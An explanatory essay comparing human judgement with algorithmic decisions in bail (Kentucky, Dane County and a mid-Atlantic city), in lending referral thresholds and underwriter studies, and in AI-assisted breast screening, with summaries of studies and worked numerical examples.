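Frequent testing creates false alarms. If a clinic tested each week's sample separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. The clinic should set its test dates in advance or use a stricter threshold for each test.

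### Deciding in advance when to stop

Apart from any legal duty to monitor the system, the clinic should write down before launch which results will trigger which action. Otherwise a manager who sees a bad figure can always find a reason to wait for the next one. Its plan might look like this:

| Audit result | Action |
|---|---|
| At least 36 errors in 682 scans that the model kept | Return the affected kinds of scan to doctors and look for the cause |
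| Doctors less accurate than the model on deferred scans | Check for fatigue or a changed mix of cases, then adjust the rule |
| Confidence outside the expected range | Recalibrate the model and reset the thresholds |
| Gap between groups above the agreed limit | Have a second doctor read the worse-served group's scans |
| Model's error rate above the doctors' on the scans it keeps | Stop automated decisions |

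The first limit follows from the sample size. At an error rate of 4%, the clinic would expect about 27 errors in 682 scans and would see 36 or more only about 6% of the time.

Stopping the system brings back the shortage of reviewers. If the clinic employs only enough doctors to read the 250 scans a week that the model defers, a full halt leaves them with 1,000 to read. The clinic needs an agreement with outside readers, or a plan for which patients can safely wait.

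## Bail: what happens when judges can override a risk score

The main argument for letting risk scores decide bail cases, instead of only advising judges, comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). According to Albright's summary, the jail population could fall by 42% with no change in crime if an algorithm made every bail decision. Results from a national dataset were similar.

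The simulation compares judges working without an algorithm to an algorithm working without judges. It does not test what happens when a judge sees the algorithm's recommendation and can reject it. Later evidence on that comes from a large mid-Atlantic city, Dane County in Wisconsin, and Kentucky.

### What the judge sees

McKay reproduces the 2011 to 2013 version of Kentucky's tool, which had twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a past conviction for escape added 3. Four other facts added 2 points each: a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified local address. The remaining six facts, such as a felony conviction, added 1 point each. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

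Someone with a pending case, a misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug abuse and no verified address would score 13, which is moderate. An additional old felony conviction would make the same person high risk. Judges heard only the risk level, from a court officer on the phone, and decided within a few minutes.

The mid-Atlantic city gave its judges a fuller report, which Angelova and colleagues describe. It contained two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed hearings and one for new arrests, and a recommendation based on both. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. The report also listed facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and an officer's warning about mental illness or a threat to a victim. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing,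 which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

Judges kept the final decision in both places. A Kentucky judge could override a recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The city's judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, the two kinds of override were about equally common, at roughly 10% and 9% of all cases.

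Some overrides are clearly justified. Shameka Parrish-Wright of the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail, told The Intercept (2020) that homeless clients return to court when the charity helps them. A tool that adds points for having no address doesn't account for that help.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) analysed 37,855 cases and 62 judges in the city. They compared the judges with the algorithm at equal release rates, and extrapolated to estimate how much misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) there would have been among the people the judges detained if they had been released.

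| Group released | Share of defendants | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| All those the algorithm would release | 84.5% | 13.8% (estimated) |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% (estimated) |

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. Releasing people by lottery would give an expected misconduct rate of 14.7% (last row), however many were released, and most judges had a higher rate.

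The comparison with a lottery is the less certain of these findings. If 15.9% of the released defendants committed misconduct, and 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released, then the rate among the 17% who were detained would have been only about 9%. A more flexible extrapolation gives 13.5% for all defendants, which implies about 2% for the detained. It is hard to believe that the people judges detained were that safe. The margins of error are also wide. Anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges could plausibly have done worse than a lottery.

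The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge. At least 74% did worse within every group of defendants the researchers examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate but raised the total number of defendants who committed misconduct. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 830, of whom about 132 missed court or had a new arrest. If the judges had released all 1,000, about 147 would have done so.

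A more sophisticated algorithm, a machine-learning model with the same inputs, reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 points on average. It did better than 95% of judges.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so there was about a one-in-three chance that at least one would show a link this strong by luck.

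Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. Estimates for individual judges were imprecise, so for further comparisons the researchers put judges in the better group if they had more than a 10% chance of having beaten the algorithm. This group therefore includes some judges who probably did not beat it. On average, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above.

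The better judges and the others weighed the facts used by the algorithm in much the same way. The researchers showed this by training a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, a technique Kleinberg and colleagues had used to conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal. If the city's judges had always decided as the model predicted, the two groups would have had nearly equal misconduct rates, both slightly above the algorithm's. Departing from those predictions improved the better judges' results and worsened the others', so the difference between the groups seems to come from how they used private information.

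The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much misconduct. They were more likely to release people with the warning signs that officers had noted, which did predict it. They also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

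In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. They also demanded money bail less often (by 10 points) and more often required supervision (by 13 points) or drug and alcohol conditions (by 9 points).

Release conditions such as supervision and treatment may themselves prevent misconduct. If so, the better judges got their results partly by predicting who would behave well and partly by helping people do so. An algorithm that only chose whom to release would lose that second benefit unless someone still set the conditions.

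### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, court officials called commissioners choose between a "signature bond", which lets a defendant go without paying, and cash bail. In an experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer saw the PSA too.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. When the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve accuracy.

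The study also evaluated how the PSA would have done alone. When its recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation was usually harsher, and following the PSA would have meant cash bail for more people who would not have committed a new crime. The false negative rates did not clearly differ. For non-white defendants, the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's.

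Whether the judge or the PSA is better depends on how bad a false positive (an unnecessary demand for cash bail) is compared with a false negative (a new crime). The judge is clearly better if a false positive counts at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. Below that, the data don't show which is better, and the PSA is not clearly better at any relative weight between 0.01 and 100. The trial therefore doesn't settle the question for anyone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary demand for cash bail, since they would give a false positive a weight below 1.

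The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Given the PSA's inputs, it too recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, but even a much better model could infer only a limited amount from a short list of facts about age, charges and criminal record.

The county's final report came out in January 2024, before the published analysis of the interim data. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. The change is visible among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crimes:

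| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Without the PSA | 58% | 19% | 23% |

These changes had no significant effect on new criminal activity, violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. New criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

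Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that cash bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, and the rest would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If so, even perfect predictions could have improved few outcomes.

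### Why both findings can be right

The findings from the city and Dane County conflict less than they appear to, because they partly rest on different comparisons. The city's judges all had the algorithm's advice, and most did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. In Dane County, advice made no clear difference to accuracy. Both can be true, because judges who use overrides badly will gain little from a good score. The remaining tension is that the algorithm alone did better than most judges in the city, while the PSA alone looked worse than the judge in Dane County.

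The city had built its algorithm from local data and updated it several times, and the algorithm predicted misconduct nearly as well as the machine-learning model. The PSA was developed for use in many places, and the evidence in the final report suggests that it did not distinguish well between higher-risk and lower-risk defendants in Dane County.

The courts also differed. In Dane County, lawyers for both sides had the PSA at hearings, whereas in the city, prosecutors almost never attended and judges decided mainly from a written report. Dane County's commissioners may therefore have had more useful private information, but neither study tested this.

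The comparisons also used different cut-offs. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations unchanged, with a harsher cut-off than the judge's. This difference can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new crime if they did not have to post bail.

| Who decides | People asked for cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
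|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Score, at the judge's rate | 250 | 145 | 145 | 290 |
| Score, at its own cut-off | 400 | 250 | 100 | 350 |

The score ranks people by risk more accurately than the judge does, so it makes fewer errors when bail is required from the same number of people. At its own cut-off, it makes more errors than the judge, including 90 more false positives. Studies of the same score could therefore conclude either that it outperforms the judge or that it leads to unnecessary bail, depending on the cut-off they use.

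The cut-off probably doesn't fully explain the result in Dane County. In the example, the harsher cut-off also reduces false negatives from 160 to 100, but the trial found no clear reduction in false negatives. That is consistent with a score that predicts poorly, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit. A direct test would be to raise the PSA's cut-off until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge required it, and then compare the two. The existing trial data could put bounds on the result of that comparison.

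### How a recommendation shifts the blame

In June 2011 a Kentucky law began recommending release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%. The tool calculated risk the same way as before.

Albright found that lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, while lenient decisions for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, did not rise similarly. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

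The judges had probably not learned anything new about the defendants. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero. A judge would have known these people were low risk without any tool.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released without money bail, and the judge rates the resulting blame at 10. The expected downside of leniency is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge rates at 3, so its expected downside is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The judge therefore requires money bail. If a lenient recommendation lets the judge shift some of the blame to the legislature, reducing it from 10 to 6, the expected downside of leniency falls to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.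 The judge now releases the defendant without money bail, even though the estimated risk hasn't changed.

The model assumes that judges face no criticism for jailing someone who would have behaved well, because nobody can observe that mistake. The data fit this account but do not measure blame directly. Judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or because doing so had become easier.

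Elections provide some further evidence that public criticism matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm made judges harsher but not noticeably more accurate.

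Whoever sets the cut-off for a recommendation influences how many people go free, even though the judge makes the final decision. Kentucky recommended leniency for scores below 14. According to Albright, a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

### The same score, different treatment

Recommendations can widen racial gaps among defendants with the same risk score. In a March 2024 version of the Kentucky study, Albright found that Black defendants benefited less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. This result deserves less weight than the main finding because the April 2025 version does not include it.

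A gap like this can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose all judges grant lenient bail to 30% of defendants. After a new recommendation, judges in county A raise that rate to 50% and judges in county B raise it to 35%. If 80% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants are in county A, the overall rate becomes 47% for white defendants and 41% for Black defendants, creating a six-point gap.

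Judges may also read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. A 2019 study described by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson, a researcher quoted in the article, explained that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. A court could check for this by comparing each judge's overrides by defendants' race, but that would miss a gap caused by differences between counties.

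Removing overrides would not always make decisions fairer. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm did among defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer than it.

### Deferring by judge or by case

One possible deferral rule would let the better judges decide as they do now and make the others follow the algorithm's ranking at their usual release rates. The gain can be roughly estimated from the city's figures. Relative to the algorithm, the better group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points and the others raised it by 3.5. If the better group heard about 22% of cases, the average is an increase of 2.4 points. Using the algorithm's ranking for every defendant would remove that increase, while using it only for the weaker judges' cases would remove about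 2.7 points (0.78 × 3.5).

Nearly all of the benefit would therefore come from restricting the weaker judges. Letting the better judges keep their discretion adds about 0.3 points, and probably less, because some of them were lucky in the same data used to classify them as better. The rule would also be hard to apply, because the researchers could not reliably measure each judge's performance even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, and a new judge would have no record.

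A rule could instead show the judge the PSA only in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for Dane County among simple ones based on the PSA's three scores. The best rule showed the PSA only when the scores for missed hearings and new crimes were both relatively high and the flag for violence was present. Only about 300 of the 1,891 cases had that flag. Compared with never showing the PSA, this rule reduced errors by one per 100 cases.

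Their cautious deferral rule also chose the PSA only for cases with high scores and the flag. On the assumption least favourable to the PSA, the rule reduced errors by four per 1,000 cases. The true gain could be larger, but these results are the best from a search through many rules on one dataset, and such searches tend to exaggerate gains. If errors in a new trial varied as much as in the earlier invented trial with 1,000 cases per arm, confirming a reduction of one error per 100 cases would take nearly 40,000 cases per arm.

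So with this tool in this county, the judge should decide almost every case, and refining the deferral rule is unlikely to help much. A more accurate score, or bail conditions that prevented more misconduct, could help more.

Where the algorithm works well, as in the city, a court could borrow the design of the federal mortgage scorecard. If the law allowed it, the court would automatically release everyone the algorithm recommends releasing and send the rest to a judge, so the algorithm alone could not jail anyone. If judges kept releasing 54% of the high-risk defendants, then based on the city's figures, about 100 more people in every 1,000 would be released, and about nine of those 100 would miss court or be arrested again.

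That estimate depends on the same uncertain extrapolation as the comparison with a lottery. It also assumes that judges would treat high-risk defendants as before, even though they would no longer see anyone else. They might become harsher from seeing only the riskiest people, or more lenient because some of those people look safe by comparison. The city could rely less on weaker judges by giving these cases to the better ones, who already hear more than the 16% of cases that the algorithm would send to a judge. It would first have to check that these judges are also better at judging high-risk defendants.

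## Lending: automatic approval, automatic refusal and the cases in between

The design suggested for bail, in which software decides the clear cases and a person decides the rest, is already common in lending. Software approves the safest applicants, usually refuses the riskiest, and refers those in between to an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. Khoei suggests that some lenders keep underwriters as protection against shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when a model's training data no longer resemble current conditions.

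### Setting the two thresholds

The earlier example of this design gave every referral a flat cost of $300, which put the referral band between a 3% and a 70% chance of default. Underwriters make errors too, and theirs cost more when the applicants are riskier. Suppose the same lender, with its $10,000 loss on a default and $1,000 profit on a good loan, has underwriters who catch 70% of the applicants who would default and wrongly refuse 10% of those who would repay, and each review costs $60. If p is the probability of default, the expected costs are:

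approve: 10,000 × p

refuse: 1,000 × (1 − p)

refer: 0.3 × 10,000 × p + 0.1 × 1,000 × (1 − p) + 60

Approval is cheapest when p is below 2.3%, refusal is cheapest above 21.5%, and referral is cheapest in between. The upper threshold is far below 70% because underwriters approve three in ten future defaulters, which gets expensive when many applicants would default. If underwriters caught only half of future defaulters, referral would be cheapest only between 3.1% and 14.2%.

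For a loss L, a profit G and a review cost k, with underwriters who catch a share c of defaulters and wrongly refuse a share w of good applicants, the thresholds are

lower = (wG + k) / (cL + wG)

upper = ((1 − w)G − k) / ((1 − c)L + (1 − w)G)

The size of the loan affects the result because a review costs about the same for a small loan as for a large one. With the same underwriters and a $60 review:

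| Loss on a default | Profit on a good loan | Approve below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 2.3% | 21.5% |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 1.5% | 22.9% |

For the smallest loan, a review always costs more than it saves, so the software should decide every case.

A lender also chooses how much to lend and at what price. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, found that automated credit scoring raised a large car lender's profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers, and the rest from offering more generous loans to safer ones. An underwriter can likewise offer a borderline applicant a smaller loan instead of refusing.

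### Two million car loan applications

*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, compared underwriters with software that fully replaced them. One of the ten largest US car lenders, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, introduced the software in 2013 and assigned each application at random to the software or an underwriter. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans.

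The software's loans earned a profit of 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters'. The software's loans also had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher and a default rate 1.6 points lower. Because refused applicants have no repayment record, we can't tell from these figures whether the software or the underwriters turned away more good borrowers.

Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender competes with others for each loan, and a high-risk borrower who wants to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needs an exception and pays a higher interest rate. An underwriter who wants to win the loan can offer a good price just below that limit. Near the limit, the underwriters' interest rates fell a further 0.27 points below the software's, and their borrowers had weaker credit records. After three years, the software's loans just below the limit had a default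 rate eight points lower than that of the underwriters' loans.

Underwriters also did worse on difficult applications. The software's profit advantage was 1.9 points among the quarter of borrowers with the highest credit scores and 4.1 points among the quarter with the lowest. On loans that were both simple and low-risk, underwriters and software did about equally well.

This is a problem for a three-way system, because the software refers the applications that are hard for it to assess, and people may find those even harder. However, this lender's underwriters dealt with dealerships and probably knew little about the borrowers beyond what was in the file.

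### Letting lenders adjust the score

Lenders who know their borrowers may have more to add to a model's recommendation. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that lend to their customers by selling goods on credit. All used a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018 the researchers gave about half of the companies, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The slider came with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

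The slider made companies depart from the recommendations 18% more than the control group. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend more overall. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more than at the companies without the slider.

The improvement came mainly from customers that were private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for publicly listed firms or for private firms with accounts. The model may already have captured most of what a supplier knew about those customers.

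The companies without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

Lenders may also have aims that the model ignores. In the 2019 version, the slider led to worse payment by customers that many suppliers were competing for, but total orders rose 68% more than in the control group. A supplier might reasonably accept some late payments for more sales. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes the slider's effects as stronger in competitive markets, which could refer to the risk, the sales or both.

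### What a loan officer learns, and what gets in the way

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines loan officers' decisions at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on officers until 2020 and then on software alone. It brought officers back in mid-2023, after regulators had capped its interest rates at 24% and competition had grown. The software analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends a decision and terms. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision, so the software advises on every case instead of deferring some to officers.

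The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended refusing 61% of them. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned more than the software's recommendations would have, by an average of 0.2% of the amount borrowed. That figure does not subtract the officers' pay. The officers reduced the profit on 43% of the loans.

The average gain is uncertain because nobody could observe what the software's terms would have earned. The researchers assumed borrowers would have defaulted equally often on either set of terms and would have borrowed in proportion to their credit limit. Officers set higher limits than the software, and larger loans earn more if nearly everyone repays. Most of this company's borrowers eventually repay the principal, partly because the company may visit those who fall behind or contact their relatives to shame them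 into paying.

Differences between loans reveal more about when officers help:

| Feature of the loan | Difference in officers' contribution, as % of amount borrowed |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family would support the borrower | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
| Existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.0 |
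| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals that day | −0.7 |
| Sales employee worked in a remote area that officers seldom visit | −0.6 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | −0.2 |

The first three rows describe soft information, which is hard to record as data. The software might record only that a borrower faces a lawsuit, while an officer can learn that the dispute should end within a month or two. Sharing a home province with a borrower could also help an officer learn about them, but the harm from favouritism seems to have outweighed any such benefit.

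The company encouraged officers to compete by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. An officer who had fallen behind could catch up by approving more loans. The figures are correlations, and some have other possible explanations. For instance, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results for borrowers with several loans to officers trusting their own judgment over the software's in complicated cases, but they did not observe the officers' reasoning.

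In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers, giving the default rate of their loans as much weight as the number of approvals. Soft information then added more to profits, and the harm from shared home provinces and remote areas shrank. But the harm from falling behind colleagues, second-guessing the software and fatigue grew. The company also separated its loan department from its sales department at about that time, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes.

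### Overriding the software in the right cases

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. Some evaluators had more information about the applicants than others, and some could also see the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators and algorithm together did better than either alone.

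Lu explained the result in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already accurate, so the improvement came from a few corrections, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. The most useful overrides came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree with. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more who defaulted.

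A lender could use this in its deferral rule by referring applications with contradictory reasons to an underwriter, even when their scores fall outside the middle band. The experiment did not test such a rule, and the underwriter would need to see the reasons to benefit in the same way.

Language models are letting software use loan officers' written impressions of borrowers, so those impressions are no longer private information, although someone still has to talk to the borrower. In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to interpret and refine loan officers' written assessments so that a model could use them to predict default.

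Borrowers use language models too. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026) found that ChatGPT improves the writing in loan applications and makes them seem stronger, but reduces the soft information they contain. An underwriter can therefore learn less from a well-written application than before, so a live conversation with the applicant may be more valuable.

Lenders can also use language models as underwriting assistants. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) trained five models on 8,400 financial reports for small-business lending. Three experts agreed with one another most about the quality of the decisions from Llama 3, a small model by current standards. But they reviewed only 70 samples, and their agreement does not show whether the borrowers would repay.

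### Thin credit files

A thin credit file records few past loans or none. With less information, a model cannot separate safe applicants from risky ones as well, so more of its estimates stay near the average. If the average lies between the two thresholds, the lender will refer more of these applicants. Suppose a lender with the thresholds of 2.3% and 21.5% has 1,000 applicants with full files and 1,000 with thin ones, and 80 in each group would default:

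| Estimated risk | Full files | Thin files | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 200 | Approve |
| 8% | 250 | 750 | Refer |
| 36% | 150 | 50 | Refuse |

The groups are equally risky and the estimates are well calibrated, but the lender refers 25% of one group and 75% of the other. As Sargeant and colleagues noted, groups that have suffered discrimination often have thinner credit files.

Whether the review helps applicants with thin files depends on how well underwriters judge those files. In each group, 920 applicants would repay. If underwriters wrongly refuse 10% of the good applicants they see, the lender turns away 119 good applicants with full files and 101 with thin ones. If they wrongly refuse 30% of the good applicants they see with thin files, the lender turns away 239 good applicants in that group.

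The evidence on this is mixed and mostly indirect. Discretion helped suppliers judge firms about which little was publicly known, but underwriters at the car lender did worst on the most complex loans. The suppliers could learn about their customers by doing business with them, which a consumer lender usually can't do with a first-time borrower.

Sargeant and colleagues doubt that overrides help under-represented applicants much. They worry most about a lender refusing someone the model tentatively predicted would repay, because that applicant would have done better with the model alone. They state that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged, but they cite only one study for this.

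Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both a lot of information about applicants and explanations from the model. This suggests that a lender with little information about an applicant should first collect more, such as bank statements. The model could then reassess the application, and an underwriter would need to see it only if it stayed in the middle band.

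Errors in a model's risk estimates can also change who gets referred, and they don't always harm the group one might expect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform and found that the platform's model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. In a three-way system, a woman whose true risk was 2% might get an estimate of 3% and go to an underwriter instead of being approved automatically. Adding gender and race to the model would correct these errors, but lenders leave them out to comply with fair lending laws.

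An audit should measure more than approval rates. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests a language model's mortgage decisions on Black and white applicants with the same credit score, measuring how often the model approves each group and how strongly its output favors one answer over the other. If the model approved both groups equally often but with less confidence for one, a rule that refers low-confidence cases to a human would refer that group more often.

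US lenders now face less federal pressure to look for such gaps. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped pursuing bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. It then moved to end liability for disparate impact, which arises when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. A high referral rate caused by thin files could be an example.

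### From car loans to mortgages

The car lender's borrowers were risky. The software's default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than the underwriters', which the researchers describe as a 6.8% improvement, so the underwriters' rate must have been about 24%. The software's advantage was smaller for borrowers with good credit scores, so a lender with safer customers would probably gain less by replacing its underwriters.

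The findings about soft information may not apply as well to consumer credit. The Chinese officers could ask about a business and its prospects, while someone reviewing a small personal loan may never talk to the borrower. Reviewing such a small loan could also cost more than it saves.

Mortgages are large enough to justify human review across a wider range of risk, but neither the car loan experiment nor the small-business studies show how accurate mortgage underwriters are. Much of what those underwriters examine, such as payslips and tax returns, is also available to software.

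The incentive problem seems to extend to mortgages. *Rise of the Machines* cites earlier research that found a jump in the number of loans just above a credit score of 620, the cut-off for selling them to investors, and a higher default rate among those loans. A mortgage lender that rewards underwriters for the number of loans they approve could therefore lose much of the benefit of referring borderline cases to them.

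## Medicine: from advice to scans that no doctor reads

More mistakes come to light in breast screening than in bail or lending, because a cancer that a clinic overlooks usually causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. Most mammograms show nothing suspicious, so software that recognised the clearly healthy ones could save a lot of work. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026).

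### How clinics read mammograms, and where software fits in

In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Most European countries use double reading, in which two people each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, colleagues settle the case, a step that British clinics call arbitration and German ones a consensus conference. Some British services also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, and some let the second reader see the first one's decision (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

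*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, sorts the uses of software into advice, second reading and triage. In triage, the software's score determines how many people, if any, read a scan.

| Role of the software | People who read each scan | Tried in |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Two | Germany |
| Second reader | One, plus arbitration if needed | Sweden, UK |
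| Triage to one or two readers | One for most scans, two for the riskiest | Sweden |
| Sole reader of low-risk scans | None for low-risk scans, two for the rest | Spain |

Only the last of these is deferral in the full sense, because only there does the software make final decisions.

Researchers judge each arrangement by its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and its specificity (the share of healthy women it clears). They also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening.

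### What radiologists do with advice

Advice is the easiest arrangement to introduce, but it doesn't reliably help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions, which on average did not improve their performance. The radiologists tended to give the predictions too little weight, unlike the physicians in earlier experiments who followed incorrect predictions.

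Doctors can also come to defer to software more as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of these findings and others almost none, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on which radiologist was on duty.

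The growing agreement may mean that radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they checked it less carefully. Patient deaths did not change, but many other things affect them, so this is little help in deciding which explanation is correct.

### Software as the second reader

A second reader has more influence than an adviser, because its disagreement forces other people to look at the scan. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's software on the records of 115,973 British women. Of the cancers, including those that came to light within 39 months of the screening, the software found 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2% respectively. The software also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

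Most of that advantage disappeared when people had the final word. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with the software in 45,602 past screenings, then asked 22 readers to arbitrate as they would in normal work. "Before arbitration" in this table means that either reader wanted a recall:

| | Two human readers | One human and the software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
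| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers flagged after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

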